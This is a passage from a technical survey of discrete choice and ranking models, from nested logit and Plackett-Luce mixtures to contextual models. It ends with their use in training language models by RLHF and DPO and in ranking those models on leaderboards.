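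The main drawback of nested logit is that the analyst has to choose the nests, and *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) notes that this choice affects the estimates. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, tested IIA on various datasets and looked for a way to find the nests from the data. In *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) put two items in the same nest if the odds between them are the same in every choice set. Real data never satisfy this rule exactly, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid pick the grouping that comes closest.

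Their results also imply a testable condition that among any three options, at least one pair must have the same odds in the triple as on its own. Choices that show the compromise effect can pass this test even when the nest that fits them groups dissimilar options. In the earlier camera example, people split evenly between any two cameras, but 45% chose the middle one when offered all three. Nested logit fits these numbers exactly with η = 0.29, but only by putting the best and the cheapest camera in the same nest, although they are the least alike.

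The model can reproduce a decoy effect only if η is above 1, which allows an added option to make another one more popular. The earlier hotel example, where a decoy raised P's share from 50% to 56%, fits if P and the decoy share a nest with η = 5.9. But with that η, the model makes the absurd prediction that adding an exact equal of P would raise the nest's odds over Q from 1 to about 59.

Cross-nested logit lets an item belong to several nests at once. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that without further restrictions this model can fit any choice probabilities, so a good fit is not evidence for it.

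### Elimination by aspects

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed that people narrow down their options one feature at a time. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as being a bus or costing less than £10, and each aspect has a positive weight. As Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, describe it, the procedure has three steps:

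1. Pick an aspect at random from those of the remaining options, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Discard every option that lacks it.
3. Repeat until one option is left.

Aspects that all the remaining options share can be ignored, because they eliminate nothing.

For the commuter, let "car" have a weight of 10, "bus" 9, "red" 1 and "blue" 1. Between the car and the red bus, the weights are 10 and 9 + 1, so each has an even chance. Between the two buses, only the colours matter, and the chances are again even. With all three on offer, the weights add up to 21:

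- The commuter picks "car" with probability 10/21 and drives.
- They pick "red" or "blue" with probability 1/21 each and take that bus.
- They pick "bus" with probability 9/21, which rules out the car, and then choose a colour with even chances.

The car's probability is 10/21, or 0.476, and each bus has 0.262. The second bus takes nearly all its passengers from the first.

Nested logit with η = 0.14 gives exactly the same probabilities. Kohli and Jedidi prove that such a match always exists when the aspects form a tree, with each broad aspect dividing into narrower ones. Choices alone therefore can't show whether people eliminate options or follow nested logit.

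Elimination by aspects is more general, because aspects can overlap in ways that no tree allows. A red car could share "red" with a bus and "car" with another car. An aspect could belong to any combination of options that includes at least one option but not all of them. Ten options have 1,022 such combinations, so many that an analyst usually has to decide in advance which aspects matter.

Kohli and Jedidi (2015) found that if people rank the aspects by Plackett-Luce and consider them in that order, the result is elimination by aspects. If every option has just one aspect of its own, this becomes a Plackett-Luce ranking of the options.

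### Correlated normal noise

Thurstone's general model allows the normal noises of different items to be correlated. Suppose the car and the two buses have equal utilities and equally variable noise, and the correlation between the buses' noises is ρ. The car's probability is then

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

with the arcsine in radians. This is 1/3 when ρ is 0, 0.385 when ρ is 0.5, and 1/2 when ρ is 1.

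The model can also give items different amounts of noise, which helps it fit the earlier experiment on gambles. Suppose both gambles have a utility of zero, and their noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 cents for the low-risk gamble and 6.6 cents for the high-risk one. The model then predicts that people choose the low-risk gamble over losing a cent 75% of the time and over gaining a cent 25% of the time. The observed figures were 75% and 30%. For the high-risk gamble, the model predicts 56% and 44%, and the observed figures were 56% and 50%.

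The model is hard to compute, however, because the probability of a ranking of n items is an integral over n − 1 dimensions with no simple formula. With ten items, it has nine free utilities and 44 free variances and correlations to estimate. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, call the model intractable. That is reasonable for a race with 43 drivers but too pessimistic for short lists, since researchers have fitted normal-noise models to rankings of four to six items.

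### From choices to rankings

A model that predicts first choices well can still give poor rankings. A random utility model can produce a ranking by drawing each item's total utility once and sorting the items, or by repeatedly choosing from the remaining items with fresh noise at each stage. The two methods agree for Plackett-Luce, but *Choosing to Rank* notes that they generally differ for other random utility models.

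If the buses are exact duplicates, the car should never rank between them, and sorting the totals never puts it there. Under repeated choice with nested logit and η close to 0, the commuter puts a bus first half the time, then chooses between the car and the other bus with equal probability. The car therefore lands between the buses in a quarter of rankings, only slightly better than the third that Plackett-Luce predicts. Picking a bus first suggests that the commuter currently prefers buses, but repeated choice ignores this.

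### Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models

When people have different tastes, an analyst can divide them into k groups, each with its own worths. The probability of a ranking is then

P(ranking) = sum over groups of (group's share of people) × (Plackett-Luce probability with that group's worths)

The analyst doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating each person's chance of belonging to each group and refitting the worths with those chances as weights. In the earlier population, half the people had worths of 8, 1 and 1 for X, Y and Z, and the other half had 1, 8 and 1. The order X, Y, Z has probability 0.4 in the first group and 0.089 in the second, so someone who gives this order has an 82% chance of belonging to the first group.

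Mixtures suit incomplete rankings well. The result about deleting items holds in each group, so it holds for the whole population. Subset and top-k rankings keep their simple formulas, averaged over the groups. In experiments on real data, Liu and colleagues found that adding groups, up to a certain number, improved the likelihood of held-out data.

The difficulty is that very different groups can produce the same rankings. The table shows two mixtures for three items.

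| Mixture | Share of people | Worths of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1, 2, 2 |
| | 50% | 8, 1, 1 |
| Second | 61.2% (30/49) | 2, 3, 3 |
| | 38.8% (19/49) | 17, 1, 1 |

In both mixtures, X comes first with probability 0.5, second with probability 0.222 and last with probability 0.278, and Y and Z are interchangeable. Each of the six orders therefore has the same probability in both mixtures, so no amount of data can show whether X's fans make up half the population or 39% of it.

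Such examples arise when a mixture has more parameters than the rankings can determine. If every item except X has the same worth within each group, only X's place carries information. With n items, X's place has n − 1 free probabilities, but k groups need k worths for X and k − 1 population shares, or 2k − 1 parameters in total. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that some mixtures are indistinguishable whenever k is at least (n + 1)/2. Two groups are always identifiable from complete rankings of four or more items.

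These counterexamples need exact ties between worths, which real groups are unlikely to have. Zhao and colleagues therefore also consider generic identifiability, which allows exceptions if randomly drawn worths and shares have zero probability of producing one. They prove it for k ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! when n, the number of items, is at least six.

| Items | Strict identifiability fails from | Generic identifiability proved up to |
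|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 groups | 2 groups |
| 8 | 5 groups | 6 groups |
| 10 | 6 groups | 24 groups |

Generic identifiability assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, groups that come close to an exception can still be very hard to tell apart.

Neither guarantee covers Gormley and Murphy's well-known analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit those ballots equally well. This wouldn't affect predictions of complete ballots, but it would undermine any description of the voters.

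### Mixtures from short rankings and pairs

Short rankings make the problem worse. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one ranking four items A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. Suppose each person ranks only three of the items. The results would be the same if the groups' orders were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Here the ambiguity does affect predictions, because the two pairs of orders have no complete ranking in common.

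*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the strict result to incomplete data. If the data contain top-k rankings up to length a and subset rankings of up to b items, identifiability fails when the number of groups is at least (a + b + 1)/2. Ballots that list only two candidates have a = 2 and b = 1, since a ranking of one item carries no information. The threshold is then 2, so even a two-group mixture is not strictly identifiable, regardless of the number of candidates.

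With only pairwise comparisons, strict identifiability also fails for two or more groups. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two groups are generically identifiable if people compare every pair of at least five items. With five items, a two-group model has nine free parameters, and there are ten pairwise probabilities to determine them. With four items, there are seven parameters but only six probabilities. According to Fang and colleagues, many other cases remain open.

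Pairs are less informative than longer rankings because two comparisons may come from people in different groups, whereas all the comparisons in a ranking come from one person. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sorting people into three or four groups from pairs alone was no better than guessing, but the groups could be recovered from longer rankings. An analyst who has several comparisons from each person should therefore record who made each one.

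### Contextual repeated selection

The models so far mostly assume that each person has a fixed order at the moment of choice. Seshadri and colleagues instead let the other available items change an item's utility. If e(i, j) is the effect of item j on the utility of item i, then

P(i from S) = exp(sum of e(i, j) over the other items j in S) / (sum of the same expression over all items in S)

The model produces a ranking by applying this formula to each successive choice, hence the name contextual repeated selection. In the commuter example, we can set the two buses' effects on each other to −ln 2 and all other effects to zero. When only two options are available, each then has probability 1/2. With all three available, each bus halves the other's worth, so the car has probability 1/2 and each bus 1/4.

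The model can also represent decoy effects by letting the decoy raise the utility of the hotel that beats it. It can represent cycles because e(i, j) and e(j, i) can produce any odds for each pair.

This takes n(n − 1) numbers, or 90 for ten items. To use fewer, Seshadri and colleagues give each item two lists of r numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. They multiply matching entries and add the products to get each effect. With 80 items and r = 4, this needs 640 numbers instead of 6,320.

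In their simulations, total squared error grew roughly as n²/m for the full model and n/m for Plackett-Luce, where n is the number of items and m is the number of rankings. Doubling the number of items would therefore require about four times as many rankings to keep the same total error with the full model, and twice as many with Plackett-Luce.

### How much better are the predictions?

Seshadri and colleagues fitted both models to four-fifths of each dataset and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of a held-out ranking, where lower is better. The last column uses the difference to show how many times as likely a typical ranking was under the contextual model as under the other.

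| Data | Plackett-Luce | Contextual, r = 8 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 | 2.2 |
| Ballots, Dublin North | 8.36 | 7.59 | 2.2 |
| Ballots, Dublin West | 6.36 | 5.86 | 1.6 |
| Ballots, Meath | 8.46 | 7.56 | 2.5 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 33,000 |
| Search engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 11 |
| PREF-SOC, a collection of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 | 0.98 |
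| PREF-SOI, a collection of incomplete rankings | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The NASCAR figure looks large because each race has 43 finishers; on average, it makes each place about 27% more likely. For sushi, guessing at random among all orders of ten items would score 15.10, so the contextual model improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as Plackett-Luce does. Setting r = 1 gave almost no gain on the races and none on the search results, but r = 4 gave most of the improvement.

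On the three sets of ballots, the contextual model's gains came near the top of the ranking but not in first place. No gain would be expected there, because every first choice is made from the full list of candidates, and worths can match any set of shares from a single list. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop. Once a voter has listed one candidate, the contextual model can raise the chances of others from the same party.

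When all voters rank the same full list, a candidate is missing from a voter's later choice only because that voter has already picked them, which is evidence about the voter's tastes. The contextual model can use this evidence even if every voter obeys IIA, so its results do not show that candidates affect each other's appeal.

The full contextual model can then go wrong when an item is missing because it was never offered. In the earlier population with two kinds of taste, people who put X first ranked Y above Z only 54% of the time. The model fits complete rankings of X, Y and Z perfectly, so it would also predict 54% for a choice between Y and Z alone. The correct figure is 69%, because that choice includes everyone, not just the people who put X first. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models avoids this mistake if it finds the right groups.

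*Choosing to Rank* had earlier tested the same kind of contextual model and one based on random walks. In the random-walk model, a walker moves between the available items, and an item's probability is the long-run share of time spent there. Both models beat Plackett-Luce on food preferences, elections, races and search results, again mainly in predicting the places after first. But the random walk doesn't solve the bus problem. If every pair has even chances, the walker moves equally fast in both directions between any two options, so it spends a third of its time at each of the three.

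### Mallows models

The best-known Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it:

P(ranking) is proportional to exp(−θ × number of pairs in a different order from the central ranking)

A larger θ keeps rankings closer to the centre, and θ = 0 makes all orders equally likely. Like the pair-by-pair model described earlier, this model multiplies a factor for each pair, but every pair has the same factor and the items have no worths.

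Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C and θ is ln 2. The order A, B, C has probability 8/21, each order with one pair reversed has 4/21, each with two pairs reversed has 2/21, and C, B, A has 1/21. The odds of A rather than C ranking first are 4 to 1 when B is present but 2 to 1 when it isn't, so the model violates IIA. It also lacks the deletion property, because A ranks above C with probability 16/21, or 0.76, when all three items are ranked, but 0.67 when only A and C are ranked.

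The model is most natural when there is one correct order and people occasionally make mistakes. It can't represent A being far ahead of B while B and C are nearly equal. Finding the best central ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large dataset.

Mallows came last on every dataset in the comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, but this is weak evidence against the model. It scored 22.23 on the sushi data, far worse than the 15.10 for random guessing. A Mallows model with θ = 0 is the same as random guessing, so a properly fitted one should have scored about 15.10 or better with thousands of rankings to learn from. The poor score is probably due to the fitting method, which used a quick approximation for the central ranking, or to the way the score was calculated.

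Mallows noise has worked better as part of a larger model. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, studied the order in which bishops appeared as witnesses in twelfth-century legal documents. Their model assumes a social hierarchy in which some bishops have no rank relative to each other, and each list follows this hierarchy apart from Mallows errors. The data supported this model more strongly than well-known models that assume a single complete order. The improvement may come more from the partial hierarchy than from the Mallows noise.

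### Which model to use

The choice of model depends on how the axiom is suspected to fail and on whether the data contain rankings of different lengths. The last column of the table shows whether deleting an item leaves the other items' probabilities unchanged.

| Suspected problem | Model to try | Deletion result holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups of similar options | Nested logit, η up to 1 | Yes, if rankings come from sorted totals |
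| Options that share overlapping features | Elimination by aspects | Yes, if people keep one order of aspects |
| Shared or unequal noise, few items | Thurstone with correlated noise | Yes, if rankings come from sorted totals |
| People with different tastes | Mixture of Plackett-Luce models | Yes |
| Decoys or cycles | Contextual repeated selection | No |
| One correct order with random slips | Mallows | No |

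The models marked "yes" can't explain decoy effects. They assume each person has a fixed order of preference, which guarantees regularity, meaning that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. An analyst whose data include both decoys and rankings of different lengths needs a contextual model and data on many different choice sets.

Plackett-Luce is often good enough for predicting first choices from a fixed list. It is also a sensible default when there are few rankings per item, since a richer model may mostly fit noise. Sometimes a model with even fewer worths predicts better. In *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, Santi and Friel (2025) grouped the top 105 men's tennis players of each season into tiers and gave each tier one worth. Most seasons needed only three or four tiers, and the model predicted results better than ordinary Bradley-Terry, although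 it still satisfies the choice axiom.

Held-out rankings are the best test of how well a model predicts if they resemble the cases it will face. A shop that plans to drop products should test its model on days when some products were missing, because a good score on the usual products may reflect patterns that disappear when the selection changes.

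## What follows when language models are trained and ranked with these models?

Developers use Bradley-Terry both to train language models and to rank them. In training, the items are responses to a prompt, and each response gets a utility, which this field calls its reward. On a leaderboard, the items are the language models, and a model's worth depends on how often people prefer its responses. A leaderboard compares the same models repeatedly, whereas a response written for training may appear in only one comparison.

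### How comparisons train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response as input and returns a reward, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged. For each comparison, the training loss is

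ln(1 + exp(−(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice, so minimizing it maximizes the likelihood. The loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.313 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and rises to 1.313 if that reward is lower by 1.

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, which in this notation is

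new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 1, this multiplies each response's probability by its worth and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, it multiplies by the tenth power of the worth instead, so if one response has twice the worth of another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 1,024. Small errors in the rewards can therefore greatly change what the language model writes.

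Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. Its loss comes from solving the equation above for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows. A response's reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If β is 1 and training doubles one response's probability and halves another's, their worths differ by a factor of 4, and the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 80%.

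### Ranked groups and partial orders

According to Halpern and colleagues, when people rank several responses, developers often split each ranking into pairs. Developers can also put the rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula to score the whole ranking.

Yamashita and colleagues use DPO's rewards in the partial-order likelihood described earlier, and automatic tests supply the comparisons. If the tests establish only one comparison, the method is the same as DPO. With more comparisons, it maximizes the probability that all of them hold in a single ranking. The table compares this method with DPO on the same comparisons split into pairs, and with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The figures are the percentages of problems on which the trained model met every requirement.

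| Task | Share of tests passed | Split into pairs | Partial-order likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems, smaller model | 42.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 |
| Short Python problems, larger model | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Introductory competition problems | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| Following up to five instructions | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.3 |

The partial-order likelihood did best in every row, but its lead over pairs was tiny for instructions, and the competition result came from a single training run. The method also gets no training signal from a group in which the tests rank no response above another.

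### Where IIA matters

Training on pairs needs a utility for each response, so it relies on the product rule. It doesn't rely on the part of IIA that keeps the odds between two responses the same when the choice set grows, because every choice set has two responses. That part starts to matter when people choose from three or more.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this in *RLHF and IIA*, using an example in which 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and nobody minds which message of their preferred kind they get. Offered two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A model fitted to these three-way choices gives the less popular message 4/3 the worth of each popular one. A model fitted to choices between pairs gives the correct ratio, 2/3.

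Xu and colleagues also derive how much support the popular kind needs to get the higher reward. If it makes up 80% of the messages on offer, it needs more than 60% support when people choose from three messages and about 66% when they choose from four. As the list grows, the threshold approaches 80%, because the popular kind's supporters divide their choices among 80% of the list.

One experiment tested this problem with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of tests. When the model was instead trained on choices among one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, its accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, but the result can be explained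 by how the choices were split. The three GPT-4 responses each got about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 response got 30%.

Splitting such choices into pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of people prefer every GPT-4 response to the GPT-3.5 response, the rest prefer the reverse, and all are indifferent among the GPT-4 responses. The table shows the odds that each kind of training data would produce.

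| Data | Estimated odds of a GPT-4 response over the GPT-3.5 one |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 2.33 |
| Favourite of four | 0.78 |
| Favourite of four, split into pairs | 0.78 |
| Complete ranking of four, scored by Plackett-Luce | 3.92 |
| Complete ranking of four, split into all its pairs | 2.33 |

Suppose three GPT-4 responses are compared with one GPT-3.5 response and only the top choice is known. If the GPT-3.5 response comes first, it beats three GPT-4 responses, but a GPT-4 response that comes first beats only one GPT-3.5 response. A complete ranking also shows how the other GPT-4 responses compare with the GPT-3.5 response, so all its pairs together give the right odds. Fitting Plackett-Luce to whole rankings uses the data better when the model is roughly right, but splitting the rankings into pairs is safer here.

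Inclusive learning, a family of methods, fails even with pairs. It is meant to make a language model produce each kind of message as often as people prefer it, and it uses a message's probability as its worth. If 60% of people prefer the first of two kinds, each message of that kind should be 1.5 times as likely as each message of the second. But with 10 possible messages of the first kind and 100 of the second, the model produces the first kind only 15/115 of the time, or 13%, rather than 60%. Ordinary RLHF avoids this particular problem because paraphrases of an answer share its original probability.

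### Near-identical responses

Near-identical responses can also distort training on pairs, but only when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold for those pairs. If it does hold, a copy gets the same worth as the original, and the other worths don't change.

For example, suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. They prefer romance to art 60% of the time, art to food 80%, and romance to food 65%. No worths fit all three figures. If every pair meets equally often, adding a second description of food has this effect:

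| Descriptions | Worth of romance | Worth of art | Worth of each food description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 2.73 | 2.54 | 1 |
| Two about food | 2.50 | 2.79 | 1 |

Art now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. The extra description doubles the number of comparisons with food, and art does best in those comparisons.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) found a similar reversal in an experiment. They used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward at first, but art did after they added near-copies.

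Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the example above, the two food descriptions would share one description's weight, which restores the original worths. In the experiment, adding near-copies hardly changed the average rewards. But the developer must choose how to measure distance between responses, and the experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

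### When a false model still gives a useful order

The main defence of Bradley-Terry is that its order can be useful even when its probabilities are wrong. As shown earlier, a fit to balanced data still gives the Borda order in that case. For this to hold in training, Halpern and colleagues require that each response has its own free utility, that the two responses in every comparison are drawn independently from the same pool, and that there is plenty of data.

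The Borda order suits a developer who wants responses that most people find acceptable, but is less suitable for one who wants the response that wins every majority vote. The order also depends on the pool, so the second food description could change it.

When pairs are not sampled equally, the fit finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair in proportion to how often people compare it (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). This is why extra comparisons between two items changed the order in the earlier example.

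Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right when the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. A response's worth is then its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers, so a response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers has a worth of 3. A developer who creates artificial comparisons from a good source and a bad source can therefore make the data fit Bradley-Terry, but the worths then describe the two sources and may not match anyone's preferences.

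The defence is weaker for real reward models, because each response's utility can't be set independently. Suppose a model's reward is a constant times a response's length, and everyone ranks four responses, from best to worst, as the ones with 200, 100, 110 and 10 words. The longer response wins five of the six pairs, so the fitted constant is positive and the 110-word response gets a higher reward than the 100-word one, although everyone ranked it lower. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such failures can occur with any of a broad family of losses when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. Later work extends this to richer reward models. A large network is far more flexible than the model in this example, but its rewards for different responses still depend on shared parameters.

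A correct order also doesn't reveal average utility. Suppose everyone prefers response Y to response Z 60% of the time, so Y's utility is 0.41 higher. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer Y three times in four, and the rest prefer it once in a thousand times. Y still wins 60% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.50 lower than Z's. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average utility, and that DPO follows the Borda order instead.

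### Disagreement that pairs can't explain

An even vote between two responses can mean several things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these meanings, however many people vote. The table gives three extreme cases and two further questions that would tell them apart.

| Reason for the even vote | How often a person asked twice gives different answers | Share with no preference, if allowed to say so |
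|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all guess | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the random variation in the first of these cases, offer different people different responses in the second, and ask for more detail in the third.

Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by how much more often two different people disagree than the same person gives different answers when asked twice. When votes split evenly, two people disagree half the time, so if people contradict themselves 20% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. The method assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given their tastes. If people remembered and repeated their first answer, disagreement would look more lasting than it is.

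Pairwise comparisons also don't reveal which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies Thurstone's model with correlated normal noise. If all responses have the same average utility, each response in a pair is chosen half the time whatever the correlations, as with the car and the two buses. The paper proves that choices of the best of three responses determine the average utilities and the correlations, apart from changes that don't affect any choice.

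Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue for having annotators judge three responses when they belong to hidden types. This is consistent with the earlier result that pairs can usually identify two Bradley-Terry groups, because that result assumes a specific number of groups, each with its own worths. Halpern and colleagues add that two comparisons from each person can reveal the types under mild conditions, so it helps to record who made each judgement.

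### Leaderboards

On a leaderboard, each comparison records which of two language models gave the better response to the same prompt. Each model has its own freely estimated worth, so the defence based on the Borda order applies more directly here than to reward models. That defence still requires suitable sampling, and the order also depends on how the leaderboard handles ties.

Suppose models P and Q have never met, but each has played 100 comparisons against model R.

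| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Odds over R, ignoring ties | Odds over R, ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 1.86 |
| Q | 75 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

P ranks above Q if the leaderboard ignores ties, and below Q if ties count as half-wins. Forcing people to choose doesn't avoid the issue, because random guesses give about the same results as half-wins. Fang and colleagues mention leaderboard models that include richer outcomes than a win or a loss. For training, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends Bradley-Terry to include ties.

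Uneven sampling affects leaderboards in the way Pukdee and colleagues describe. For example, an organiser who often matches models with similar ratings gives those pairs more influence over the ranking.

The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. If P beats Q on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts, P wins 55% of the time when half the prompts are about coding, but 46% when a fifth are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) allows rankings to differ between contexts in this way and aims to recover average utility.

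A developer could influence a leaderboard's order by entering near-duplicate models. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example about training that also applies to leaderboards. Three of five people prefer blue to red. When green is added, all five rank it immediately below red. These are the same five ballots as in the discussion of pooled preferences, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts red first. If red and blue were language models, red's developer could take first place by entering a slightly worse version of red. The example shows that this is mathematically possible, not that it has happened on a real leaderboard. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theory could apply to language models, but their experiment used only written answers.

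Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the reversal as a failure of IIA, by which they mean a version of Arrow's voting condition. The reversal doesn't test Luce's condition, because nobody chose from all three colours at once.

They propose replacing the Borda order with a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the items that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. Blue gets a probability of 1 because it wins both its majority contests. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability over several items. Adding exact copies of an item doesn't disturb the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close to the original.
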